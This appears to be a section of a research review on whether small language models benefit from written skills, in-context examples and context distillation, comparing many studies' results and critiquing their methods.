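If small models struggle with long skills, shorter skills should help them. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* compares GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller product tier, with GPT-5.5 on 40 SkillsBench tasks. In one version of the skills, a program deleted some sentences and kept the rest word for word. In others, a language model condensed each skill into short instructions under headings. The table gives success rates in percent.

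| Skill | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | Not tested |
| Original | 42.5 | 64.2 |
| Some sentences deleted | 44.2 | Not tested |
| Condensed by GPT-5.5 | 29.2 | 55.8 |
| Condensed by GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5 | 50.0 |

Deleting sentences made the skills 22% shorter and did no clear harm. Having a model condense them removed most of GPT-5.4 mini's gain from the originals, probably because the rewriting lost important details. The rewriting model never saw the tasks or the agent's performance, whereas MASA had access to both.

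There is no consistent sign that the smaller model lost more points. With GPT-5.5's condensed skills, GPT-5.4 mini lost 13.3 points and GPT-5.5 lost 8.4, but with GPT-5.4 mini's versions, they lost 10.0 and 14.2 respectively. These differences are also uncertain, since only one of eight comparisons, between the two agent models using GPT-5.5's condensed skills, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

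Shortening didn't save money either. OpenAI charges less for text that an agent resends at each step, and 95% of the input qualified for the lower rate.

*Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) had earlier compared detailed checklists with general principles. With the checklists, GPT-5.5 scored 0.7 points higher and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 6.7 points lower, but both differences could be due to chance. Adding a worked example raised scores by about a point. The level of detail may matter less for strong models than for the small Qwen3 models, but with only 30 tasks, the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than roughly 8 to 16 points.

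### Examples that a model writes for itself

A model may follow its own explanations more easily than those of a stronger model. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting up to 128 solved maths problems in the prompt. The solutions came from the dataset, the model itself or a stronger model. The table shows Qwen3 8B's accuracy on number theory, in percent, averaged over five orderings of the examples.

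| Number of examples | From the dataset | Its own | From Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 86.3 |
| 32 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 89.6 |
| 64 | 88.0 | 91.1 | 88.2 |
| 128 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 81.2 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that examples work best when the model can easily understand them, which favours the model's own examples. But the stronger model's examples did better in sets of 16 and 32. If Qwen3 8B had been unable to follow those examples, they should have done worse in these small sets too.

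On geometry, Llama 3.1 8B did at least as well with its own examples as with a stronger model's, scoring up to 2.6 points higher, even though all of its own examples led to wrong answers. The benefit therefore can't depend entirely on learning correct solutions. Familiar phrasing and format may also help.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. Chung and colleagues kept the questions and answers of 128 geometry examples but replaced the reasoning steps in every example with those from the first. Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.8%, and Qwen3 14B's from 73.1% to 70.6%. Most of the models' success evidently didn't depend on learning procedures from the examples. Chung and colleagues regard the drops as evidence that the models do learn procedures this way, and they may be right.

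Chung and colleagues also suggest that stronger models need their own examples less. In the repeated number theory tests, the 14B model gained 3 to 4.5 points from using its own examples instead of the dataset's, and the 8B model gained at most 3.

### Understanding guidance and carrying it out

Giving the same text to models of different sizes is the best way to find out whether small models fail to understand guidance. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) had models develop skills through practice and then swapped the skills between models. It put the full text of the skills in the prompt, so no agent had to find or open one. The table shows scores before and after adding skills from the model named at the top of each column.

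| Model | Long documents, 4B's skills | Spreadsheets, 27B's skills | Maths, 27B's skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 30.2 → 28.5 | 14.6 → 33.0 | 29.1 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.9 → 40.3 | 24.3 → 50.5 | 28.2 → 59.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.1 → 52.9 | 40.8 → 81.7 | 33.9 → 61.9 |

On long documents, skills written by the 4B model raised the 27B model's score by 10.8 points but slightly lowered the 4B model's own score. The 4B model had written useful guidance that it could not apply. Tang and colleagues found that the long documents distracted small models, which went back to their usual way of reading instead of following the search steps.

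On maths, all three models gained 28 to 31 points from the same skills, so a small model can make full use of a larger one's guidance. Small models seem to have less trouble understanding the guidance than following it throughout a long task. On spreadsheets, the gains rose with model size, though the 27B model was using skills fitted to itself.

Skills can also be too well adapted to a small model. The 4B model's spreadsheet skills cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 18.1%. The skills included workarounds, such as writing commands on a single line, that helped the 4B model avoid errors but stopped Gemini from writing complete scripts.

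Other experiments with borrowed guidance also show no consistent effect of model size. In *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), Qwen3.5 9B scored 98.5% on ALFWorld with a skill library from GPT-4o, above GPT-4o's 96.3%. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) gave many models the same package of lessons. Larger models generally gained more on one benchmark, but on retail customer service the smallest model gained 13.4 points and three larger ones had no measurable gain.

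It is also unclear whether models should write their own guidance. The coding agents in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) benefited from other models' memories but did better with their own. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), Mistral Large did better with borrowed rules, completing 28.9% of banking tasks with rules from Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.0% with its own. That comparison favours Sonnet's rules, which were complete from the start, while Mistral had to build its own from nothing during the test. Tablan and colleagues also work for the company that makes the memory system.

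If the shop's small model checks the order date in short conversations but not in long ones, simpler wording is unlikely to fix the problem, but repeating the rule later in the conversation might. In one experiment reviewed by Kutomanov, models received requirements at different points in a long conversation, and repeating them all at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points.

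## Training written guidance into the weights

If a small model loses track of a rule in long conversations, the shop could use context distillation to train the rule into its weights, so the model no longer has to find it in its context. In several experiments from 2026, small models improved a lot after this kind of training, in one case with lessons that had made them perform worse when given as text. But a model can score higher after the training without learning what the guidance says.

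### The loss

In context distillation, the teacher has the guidance in its context and the student doesn't. Let c be the guidance, x the customer's message and y a reply. At each position t in the reply, both models give a probability to every possible next token. Training minimises

loss = average over t of D(teacher given c, x and y_<t ; student given x and y_<t)

where y_<t is the reply up to that position and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The loss is zero if the student behaves without the guidance exactly as the teacher does with it.

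D is usually a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, then, summing over all tokens,

forward KL = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

reverse KL = Σ q log(q ÷ p)

Suppose a reply can start with only "When", which leads to a question about the order date, or "Sure", which leads to a promise of a refund. The table gives both divergences for two imaginary cases, using natural logarithms.

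| Teacher: "When", "Sure" | Student: "When", "Sure" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 1% | 50%, 50% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 50%, 50% | 99%, 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL is large when the student often writes things the teacher almost never would. Forward KL is large when the student leaves out things the teacher often writes. If a small student can't copy its teacher in every respect, minimizing forward KL tends to make it spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, while minimizing reverse KL tends to make it concentrate on a few of the teacher's most likely replies.

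Reverse KL works slowly when the student rarely does the right thing, although it sounds safer for a shop that wants its rule followed. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that reverse KL's push on a token is proportional to the student's own probability for that token. If the student gives "When" a probability of 0.1% and the teacher gives it 99%, the push is about 0.01 with reverse KL and 0.99 with forward KL.

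The choice of which model writes the reply y also matters. In off-policy training the teacher writes it, and nearly all the replies start with "When". The student therefore gets almost no practice at continuing after "Sure", though it may start its own replies that way in real use. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

In on-policy training, the student writes the reply, and the teacher, which can see the rule, supplies the probabilities for the next token. If the student starts with "Sure", the teacher might favour a continuation such as "once I've checked the date", so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes.

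### On-policy context distillation, step by step

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, from Microsoft, combines on-policy training with reverse KL. Its method, OPCD, repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a question without the guidance and writes a reply.
2. The teacher receives the guidance, the question and the student's reply. It writes nothing, but computes its own probabilities at each position in the reply.
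3. The program computes the reverse KL at each position, using only the student's 256 likeliest tokens, and averages over the reply.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to lower this average.

The training needs no correct answers, and the experiments used only 50 rounds of 128 replies. The teacher and student usually started as the same model, with the teacher's weights frozen. Freezing them was important. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, Qwen3 4B reached 53.9% with a frozen teacher but 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student.

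In one experiment, the guidance was a five-sentence system prompt for multiple-choice medical questions. It instructs the model to analyse the options carefully and explain its reasoning, but contains no medical facts. The table gives the accuracy of two Llama models, in percent.

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Off-policy distillation | OPCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
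| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |

The 3B model gained 16.9 points from OPCD, and the 8B model gained 8.3. The 3B model's normalised gain was also larger (42% against 26%). Training almost closed the 9-point gap between the two models.

Surprisingly, the students beat models that still had the prompt. One likely reason is that the students practised on thousands of similar questions, which the prompted models never saw. Selecting among checkpoints probably helped too. The researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model during training, every two steps and reported the average score of the three that did best on the test questions. The prompted models' scores involved no such selection.

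*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with other system prompts and averaged the last three checkpoints regardless of their scores. Distillation raised the 3B model from 60.0% to 74.8%, slightly above its score with the prompt (73.2%), and the 8B model from 65.8% to 77.1%, slightly below its score with the prompt (79.2%). Distillation therefore seems to keep most or all of a good prompt's value at both sizes, but these results give less reason to expect it to beat the prompt by 10 points.

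### Lessons that hurt as text and helped as training

The Microsoft researchers also distilled lessons from experience. Qwen3 8B worked through 30 maths problems and wrote general lessons after each, without feedback on whether its answers were right. One lesson was to fix a position in problems about circular arrangements, to avoid counting rotations separately. The lessons could total up to 16,384 tokens.

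The 8B model's accuracy on new problems rose from 75.0% to 77.6% when the lessons were in its context. After OPCD training, it scored 79.7% without the lessons in its context. Condensing the experience into lessons mattered, because in a related test, putting the full solutions in the context lowered accuracy by almost 5 points.

The researchers then tried the 8B model's lessons on Qwen3 1.7B and 4B. Adding the lessons to the small models' context lowered their accuracy. But both small models improved when they were trained with the 8B model as the teacher and the lessons in the teacher's context.

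This result favours training over prompting for small models, but the two conditions also differ in other ways. The 8B teacher is better at maths than its students, so they would probably have learned something from it even if it had been given no lessons. Training them with an 8B teacher that has no lessons would show how much the lessons contributed. The prompt for the text condition also asked the models to explain which lessons they were using and how, which is extra work for a small model.

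Small models can sometimes use a larger model's lessons when given them as text. In an experiment by Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, Qwen3.5 4B used maths skills from a 27B model this way. Those skills had been through repeated trials, while the Microsoft lessons had only been joined together.

Small models can also learn from their own lessons through OPCD. Qwen3 1.7B played Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, with some of the rules left out. It won 6.3% of games at first, 20.2% with its own lessons in context, and 26.5% after OPCD. Its score on IFEval, the test of simple instructions, was 67.3% before training and 67.1% afterwards. Off-policy distillation lowered it to 65.1%.

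### Meta's behaviour handbook

*Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested one set of lessons both as text and as a source of training data. The work, done mostly at Meta, used a 70B reasoning model that DeepSeek made from Llama. The model solved maths problems, criticised its own solutions, and turned the criticisms into short named instructions called behaviours. One of these, "systematic counting", advises going through the possibilities digit by digit to avoid missing any or counting any twice. From 1,000 problems the model produced a handbook of 785 behaviours, some based on wrong solutions.

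To test guidance given as text, the researchers put behaviours on the same topic as the problem in the context. The AIME competition problems have no topic labels, so the researchers used a search to select the 40 most relevant of 1,457 behaviours. The 70B model and Qwen3 32B used up to 46% fewer tokens and were about as accurate as before, or more accurate. The researchers did not run this test on any small model.

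To create the training data, the 70B model attempted each problem, wrote behaviours for it, then solved it again with those behaviours in its context. The new solutions often mentioned the behaviours, such as the rule that dividing by a fraction is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. Students with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters then trained on the questions and new solutions, without the behaviours in their context. This is an off-policy form of context distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's text rather than its probabilities. A comparison group trained on ordinary solutions from the same teacher.

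On AIME, the students trained on the behaviour-based solutions were more accurate at nearly every limit on answer length, and used fewer tokens. Better answers in the training data can't explain much of this, since 44.4% of the behaviour-based solutions were correct, compared with 42.7% of the ordinary ones. Didolkar and colleagues conclude that the students picked up useful ways of reasoning.

They may be right, but the limits on answer length ranged from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, so a student that learned only to write more concisely would finish more problems before reaching the limit. The results also provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Only the 8B Llama counts as small here, and the researchers highlight a 14B model rather than the smallest one.

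### A model as its own teacher

A team without access to a larger model can use the same model as teacher and student, as OPCD usually does. The teacher then does better than the student only because it has extra context, so the method depends on how well the model learns in context.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses demonstrations as the extra context. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), gives the teacher a question and an expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own words. The student receives only the question and generates an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing moving average of the student's.

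A demonstration can turn a weak model into a good teacher. In a test of choosing the right software tool call, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% with them. The demonstrations contained the answers, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than an ordinary fine-tuned model did (a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26), so the student had less to change.

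On chemistry questions, the advantage of SDFT over ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations grew with model size. Qwen2.5 3B did worse with SDFT, the 7B model did 4 points better, and the 14B model did 7 points better. Shenfeld and colleagues think the 3B model was too weak at learning from context to be a useful teacher.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) used feedback as the extra context. In one example, a user asks Qwen3 8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a range that ends at n + 1, which in Python includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n". The same model then reads the feedback and recomputes the probability of each token in its original answer. The probabilities change mainly around the end of the range, so training corrects that part and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

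GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that GEPA was compared with, gives every token in an attempt the same credit or blame. On recent programming problems, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a newer method.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO was slight in the smallest Qwen3 models and grew with model size. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5 1.5B. A mixture weighted 90% towards GRPO worked much better than SDPO alone for Qwen3 0.6B, but slightly worse for the larger models. This fits the idea that the smallest model can't reliably identify its own mistakes.

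The SDFT and SDPO results are not fully independent, since Shenfeld and Hübotter worked on both and both size comparisons used Qwen models. They also measure self-teaching only relative to another kind of training, so the 3B model in the SDFT test may have improved a good deal, just less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 3B gained about 15 points with itself as the teacher even in the more cautious experiment by Wang and colleagues, so self-teaching can work at 3 billion parameters. The guidance in that experiment was a short prompt about answering carefully, which is probably easier to use than a chemistry solution.

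Self-teaching also takes longer than ordinary fine-tuning because the student model has to generate new answers throughout training. SDFT took about four times as long.

### When the student never succeeds

On-policy training has another weakness that probably affects small models more. The teacher can evaluate only what the student writes, so a student that never comes close to the right behaviour gets little useful feedback.

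Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, had Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 10B try each maths problem 128 times. They grouped the problems by how often each model solved them, then trained that model on each group. The teacher was the same model, given hints drawn from a comparison of its own attempt with a correct solution.

On problems the student already solved more than 60% of the time, on-policy training beat off-policy training. On problems it had never solved, off-policy training helped substantially, while on-policy training hardly helped, even though the teacher's hints were useful. The same happened on new problems the student had never solved.

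A second experiment shows why. The researchers invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour" and varied the length of the answer from 4 to 32 tokens. Off-policy training taught answers of every length quickly. On-policy training taught the 4-token answers first, then the longer ones in order of length, because the teacher can't usefully correct the next part of an answer until the student has started writing the first part.

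Reverse KL may have made the problem worse, because it does little to raise the probability of tokens that have low probability under the student. Hao and colleagues used it for their on-policy training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked best for SDFT in practice, even though their theory favored reverse KL.

A small model fails at more tasks, so on-policy training will more often do little for it. To address this, Hao and colleagues have the teacher rewrite only the part of an attempt that went wrong, starting from the student's own text, and train the student on the rewritten part. The table gives success rates, in percent, for Qwen3 8B on two agent tasks.

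| Training | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 22.9 |
| Off-policy | 43.4 | 18.4 |
| On-policy (OPCD) | 23.4 | 24.4 |
| Rewriting only the faulty part | 52.4 | 33.1 |

Neither standard method was reliable. Off-policy training more than doubled the score in the simulated shop but lowered the score on household tasks, and on-policy training added little to either score.

The refund rule should be easier to learn on-policy than a hard maths problem, because an assistant that already asks for the date sometimes only has to learn to ask more often. If it never asks, the shop could start by training it on some conversations written by a model that has the rule in its prompt, then switch to on-policy training.

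### Which teacher suits which student

A team with a larger model must decide whether to use it as the teacher or let the small model teach itself. Armandpour and colleagues at Apple tried to answer this for Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B without training either model. They had each student model answer the same question 200 times, then continued many of the answers from the points where they diverged. They used the results to estimate how much each possible next token would improve the student's chance of a correct final answer.

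They used these estimates to compute the ideal direction for training to push the student's probabilities, then compared it with the direction a given teacher would push them. A score of 1 means the directions agree, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite. The table gives average scores for yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) and multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU).

| Teacher | 0.6B, BoolQ | 0.6B, MMLU | 1.7B, BoolQ | 1.7B, MMLU |
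|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student with a correct solution of its own | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| The student with a summary of a correct solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |

The 0.6B student did better with its own guidance than with the 8B model's. The 1.7B student did as well with the 8B model's guidance as with any other on BoolQ, but not on MMLU. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a very small student can't follow a much larger model's reasoning but can follow a solution written in its own style.

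All the scores are close to zero, with margins of error of 0.02 to 0.04, so most of the differences between teachers are uncertain. The clearest finding is that teachers, on average, gave better guidance on attempts that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one. The guidance was noisier when the student was already on course. A teacher can also disagree with its student only over style, such as writing "four" instead of "4".

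In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained each student with its own original version as the teacher. The teacher received one of five kinds of information about each maths problem: the full solution, the name of a suitable strategy, a general way of looking at the problem, the category of problem, or just the final answer. The table gives average scores on three competitions, in percent.

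| What the teacher saw | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| General view | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The 1.7B student did best when its teacher saw the full solution, while the larger students did best with a short hint. The hints averaged 18 to 39 tokens and the full solutions 657. But the best hint's advantage was only about 1.5 points, and each score is the student's highest on each competition during training. Three repeated runs did confirm a small average advantage at 4B and 8B for two of the hints, the general view and the category.

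All three students improved, and the smallest improved most, which is further evidence that small models can teach themselves. But strangely, a problem's category was nearly as useful to the teacher as a complete solution, even though it gives almost no information about how to solve the problem. The teacher also used Qwen's reasoning mode and the student did not, so some of the improvement may come from that difference rather than from the information.

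### Did the student learn the guidance?

Hao and colleagues tested the same suspicion by giving the teacher context that should not help. They trained Qwen3 8B with OPCD on maths and replaced the correct solutions in the teacher's context with solutions to other problems, or with wrong ones. The student still improved substantially. They then tried three general instructions that contain no mathematics. The table gives the average gain on three competitions.

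| What the teacher saw | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct solution | 10.6 |
| "Brief": cut unnecessary reasoning and answer quickly | 17.5 |
| "Decisive": choose one approach and don't go back | 16.9 |
| "Critical": question every step and consider alternatives | 1.7 |

Telling the teacher to be brief produced a better student than showing the teacher correct solutions. The instructions to be brief and decisive made the teacher much more certain about each next token, while the correct solutions and the instruction to be critical hardly did. Hao and colleagues think much of the gain from on-policy context distillation may come from this added certainty.

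"Be brief" is guidance about how to act, so the experiment is good evidence that training can instil a way of working. But it also means that a higher score is not enough to conclude that the student has learned the particular lessons in its teacher's context. The same doubt applies to the 16.9 points that Llama 3.2 3B gained from a medical prompt containing no medical information.

Some gains may come from learning something even simpler, such as the answer format. In another test in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the models had to say whether a text was offensive. Without the prompt, which specified the answer format, Llama 3.2 3B scored 30.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes/no questions. Many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. If so, learning the format may account for much of its rise to 83.1% after OPCD.

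Researchers can avoid these problems by testing for something that only the guidance could have taught. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. At first it could answer none of the questions about them, and becoming more certain could not have supplied the missing facts. After training, it got 89% fully right with SDFT and 80% with ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, it scored 98% with SDFT and 80% with ordinary fine-tuning.

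The same study found that a student can copy wording that only makes sense when the guidance is present. Some students started their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", as their teachers had, although only the teachers had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly stopped this.

A behavioural equivalent of the disaster questions would be a rule that the model doesn't follow by default. For the shop, the test would count how often the trained assistant looks up the date and compare that with an assistant trained the same way but with an irrelevant rule in the teacher's context. A higher customer satisfaction score would not show that the assistant had learned the rule, since a brisker assistant might also raise it.

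### Putting the prompt back

If a model has learned a prompt thoroughly, showing it the prompt again should make no difference. Wang and colleagues tested this on students trained with OPCD, using 14 combinations of model and task. In eight combinations, restoring the original prompt or hints clearly lowered accuracy. The table shows six of the 14. Its last column gives the share of correct answers (or won games) that became wrong (or lost) when the context was restored.

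| Student and task | Without the context | With it restored | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 77.1% | 75.0% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, offensive texts | 73.8% | 77.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Sokoban | 51.0% | 32.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, Frozen Lake | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, maths | 77.4% | 78.4% | 7.1% |

After training, the 3B model was less accurate on the medical questions with the prompt than it had been with the same prompt before training (73.2%). This can happen because the loss compares the student with the teacher only when the student has no prompt, so nothing in the training controls what the student does when it has one.

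The last column somewhat overstates the damage in games and maths because the models chose their tokens partly at random there, so some successes would have become failures anyway. On the medical and offensive-text questions, the models always chose the most likely token, so the changes come from the prompt. Each result comes from a single training run.

Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the loss:

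total loss = OPCD loss + β × KL(student without the prompt ‖ student with the prompt)

The extra term pulls the student's behaviour with the prompt towards its behaviour without it, and β, usually 0.5, sets how strongly. With this term, the 3B model scored 74.7% on the medical questions without the prompt and 75.3% with it. The share of successes lost fell in 12 of the 14 combinations. However, the term also trains the student to ignore hints it has not yet fully learned from. On Frozen Lake, where the 1.7B student still benefited from the hints after training, the term lowered its score with them from 86.5% to 70.1%.

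Model size has no consistent effect here. The 3B Llama lost more of its correct medical answers than the 8B did, but larger students lost more than smaller ones on the offensive-text questions with a Qwen3 8B teacher. The larger students also wrote longer replies, which may let small differences grow further.

These tests restored the same guidance that the student had trained on, but a shop is more likely to change its guidance. If it trains the assistant to check the order date and later writes in the system prompt that only the delivery date counts, the new instruction has to override a trained habit. Small Qwen3.5 models were bad at overriding habits in Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments, so the shop might have to train the model again.

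## Whether small models learn a disposition or its style

A rule about order dates covers one situation. A shop might also want its assistant to have a disposition, which is a tendency that shows across many kinds of task, such as checking its work or admitting when it isn't sure. In 2026, an attempt to train dispositions into very small models mostly taught them the phrases that go with good habits. Other experiments have changed what small models do as well as how they talk, so the 2026 result may be due to the training rather than the size of the models.

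### Telling a disposition from a phrase

Suppose the trained assistant starts writing "Let me double-check that date." It has learned to check its work if it then looks up the order again and sometimes corrects itself, but it has learned only a phrase if it just repeats its answer. Evaluators have to look at what the assistant does after writing the phrase to tell the difference, preferably on tasks unlike those in the training data.

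For admitting uncertainty, a good test is whether the model hedges more when it is wrong. Sadasivan (2026), in *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, measured this as

assertion asymmetry = share of wrong answers stated confidently − share of correct answers stated confidently

Google's Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, answered 100 questions about French cooking. It was confident in 38 of its 42 wrong answers and 53 of its 58 correct ones. The asymmetry, which is the confident share of wrong answers minus the confident share of correct ones, was −0.009. It should be well below zero if a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Training the model to add "I may be mistaken" to every answer would make it sound humbler, but the asymmetry would be zero.

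Counting phrases is a poor test of whether a small model has learned a disposition. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), a 1.5B reasoning model wrote "Wait" 75% more often than a 14B model on a set of competition maths problems, although larger models scored higher. But the word can help a model correct itself. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Qwen3 14B with its reasoning mode off could already correct errors but rarely started to, and adding "Wait" to its output raised its accuracy from 11.7% to 86.8%.

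### A coding gain that disappeared

Sadasivan tried to train seven dispositions, including humility, persistence and criticism of one's own work. Larger open models produced each training example in four stages. The first stage supplied warmth, the second careful work and the third criticism, and the last combined these into an answer that was honest about uncertainty. Sadasivan trained the first student, Qwen3 0.6B, on 1,085 examples with LoRA. Later students also had preference training, which makes the better of two replies more likely relative to the worse one.

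The student's gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, depended on the length limit for answers. Its score doubled when the test stopped every answer after 512 tokens, but a longer limit reversed the result.

| Limit on answer length | Before training | After training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 |

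The longer limit more than doubled the untrained model's score and hardly changed the trained model's. The short limit had probably stopped the untrained model before it finished its code. Sadasivan blames long passages of reasoning in the trained model's answers, but those would have lowered its score under the short limit. The 8-point loss is only 13 problems, so some of it may be chance, but the results no longer show a gain.

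A second result disappeared. An AI judge had rated the trained model 33.9 points higher for handling uncertainty well, apparently because the judge counted hedging phrases as good judgement. When the judge used the same instructions for both models, the trained one scored 12.07 out of 25 and the untrained one 12.39.

Sadasivan then told the models that their first answers were wrong and counted how often they recovered. The trained model had learned to write things like "let me reconsider", but it recovered only 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the untrained model. Sadasivan doesn't report the number of conversations, so the drop may not mean much. It matters more that the new phrases brought no improvement. The untrained model rarely recovered either, so it had little ability for a new habit to bring out.

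Length limits can also distort tests of self-correction. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged the answers that models of up to 8B parameters gave to multiple-choice questions. When replies were too short for the models to finish reasoning, giving in to a user and correcting a real mistake looked like one tendency. When longer replies were allowed, the results showed two separate tendencies.

### Was size the cause?

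Sadasivan concludes that fine-tuning at this scale transfers style but not the underlying ability, and acknowledges that the result may not hold for models with 4B or more parameters. No larger model had the same training, so the experiment can't show that small size caused the failure.

The training data are another likely cause. In 89% of the examples, the teachers wrote essays rather than code. After training on these examples, Qwen3 1.7B answered programming questions with essays about code, and its coding score fell from 83.5% to 67.7%. A much larger model might have done the same. Both Qwen students lost about a fifth of their original score, so there is no sign that the smaller one lost a larger share.

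Sadasivan also trained Gemma 4 E2B on answers about French cooking that contained the right facts. The share of required facts in its answers to 100 new questions still fell, from 45.2% to 37.9%, so bad data don't explain everything. Sadasivan argues that training reinforced the style most because the teachers' answers all had the same warm openings and headings, while the facts differed. This is plausible, but it would apply to large models too.

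Two methods that did not change the model's weights also failed. One weakened parts of the attention mechanism. The other used a simple classifier to predict from Gemma's internal state whether its answer was correct, so that the system could hedge doubtful answers. Given one correct and one wrong answer, the classifier ranked the correct one higher 68% of the time in the first test but only 52% on new questions, close to guessing. These failures broaden the negative result, but the models were again all very small.

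Earlier research had found that style spreads more easily than substance. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. As the training data grew, the models went from using lists in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did to 81%, but their accuracy on factual questions fell. The table gives the accuracy scores in percent. ChatGPT scored 31%.

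| Model | No imitation training | Varied ChatGPT conversations | 6,000 similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The 13B model, slightly too large to count as small here, had the same problem as the 7B. Training on examples that matched the test helped both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that improving the base model helps more than adding imitation data, using model size as a stand-in for quality. But a model that lacks facts could still learn good habits. The imitation models did write less toxic text, which is a change in conduct.

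Empty reflection also occurs in large models. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when large reasoning models reflect after giving an answer, they rarely change it significantly. Size may still affect how well training can fix this. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained models on their own critiques and improved their self-correction, but 1.5B models gained little. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), models started to reflect openly before they became good at correcting errors, so some of the weakest models may use the language of reflection without being able to correct their errors.

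### Character and principles in small models

Character training tries to change an assistant's whole personality. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to adopt 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving and malicious. Each character was first written as a constitution of about ten first-person statements. For preference training, a larger model with the constitution in its prompt wrote the preferred replies, and the student (the model being trained) wrote the rejected ones without the constitution. The student then trained on 12,000 of its own texts, in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

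To see how deep the change went, the researchers had the original model write the first reply in a conversation and the trained model continue it. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters the continuation came from. Its F1 score was 0.95 for both the 4B Gemma and the 8B Llama, and 0.86 for the 7B Qwen. The trained models also usually stayed in character better than prompted ones when told to stop role-playing.

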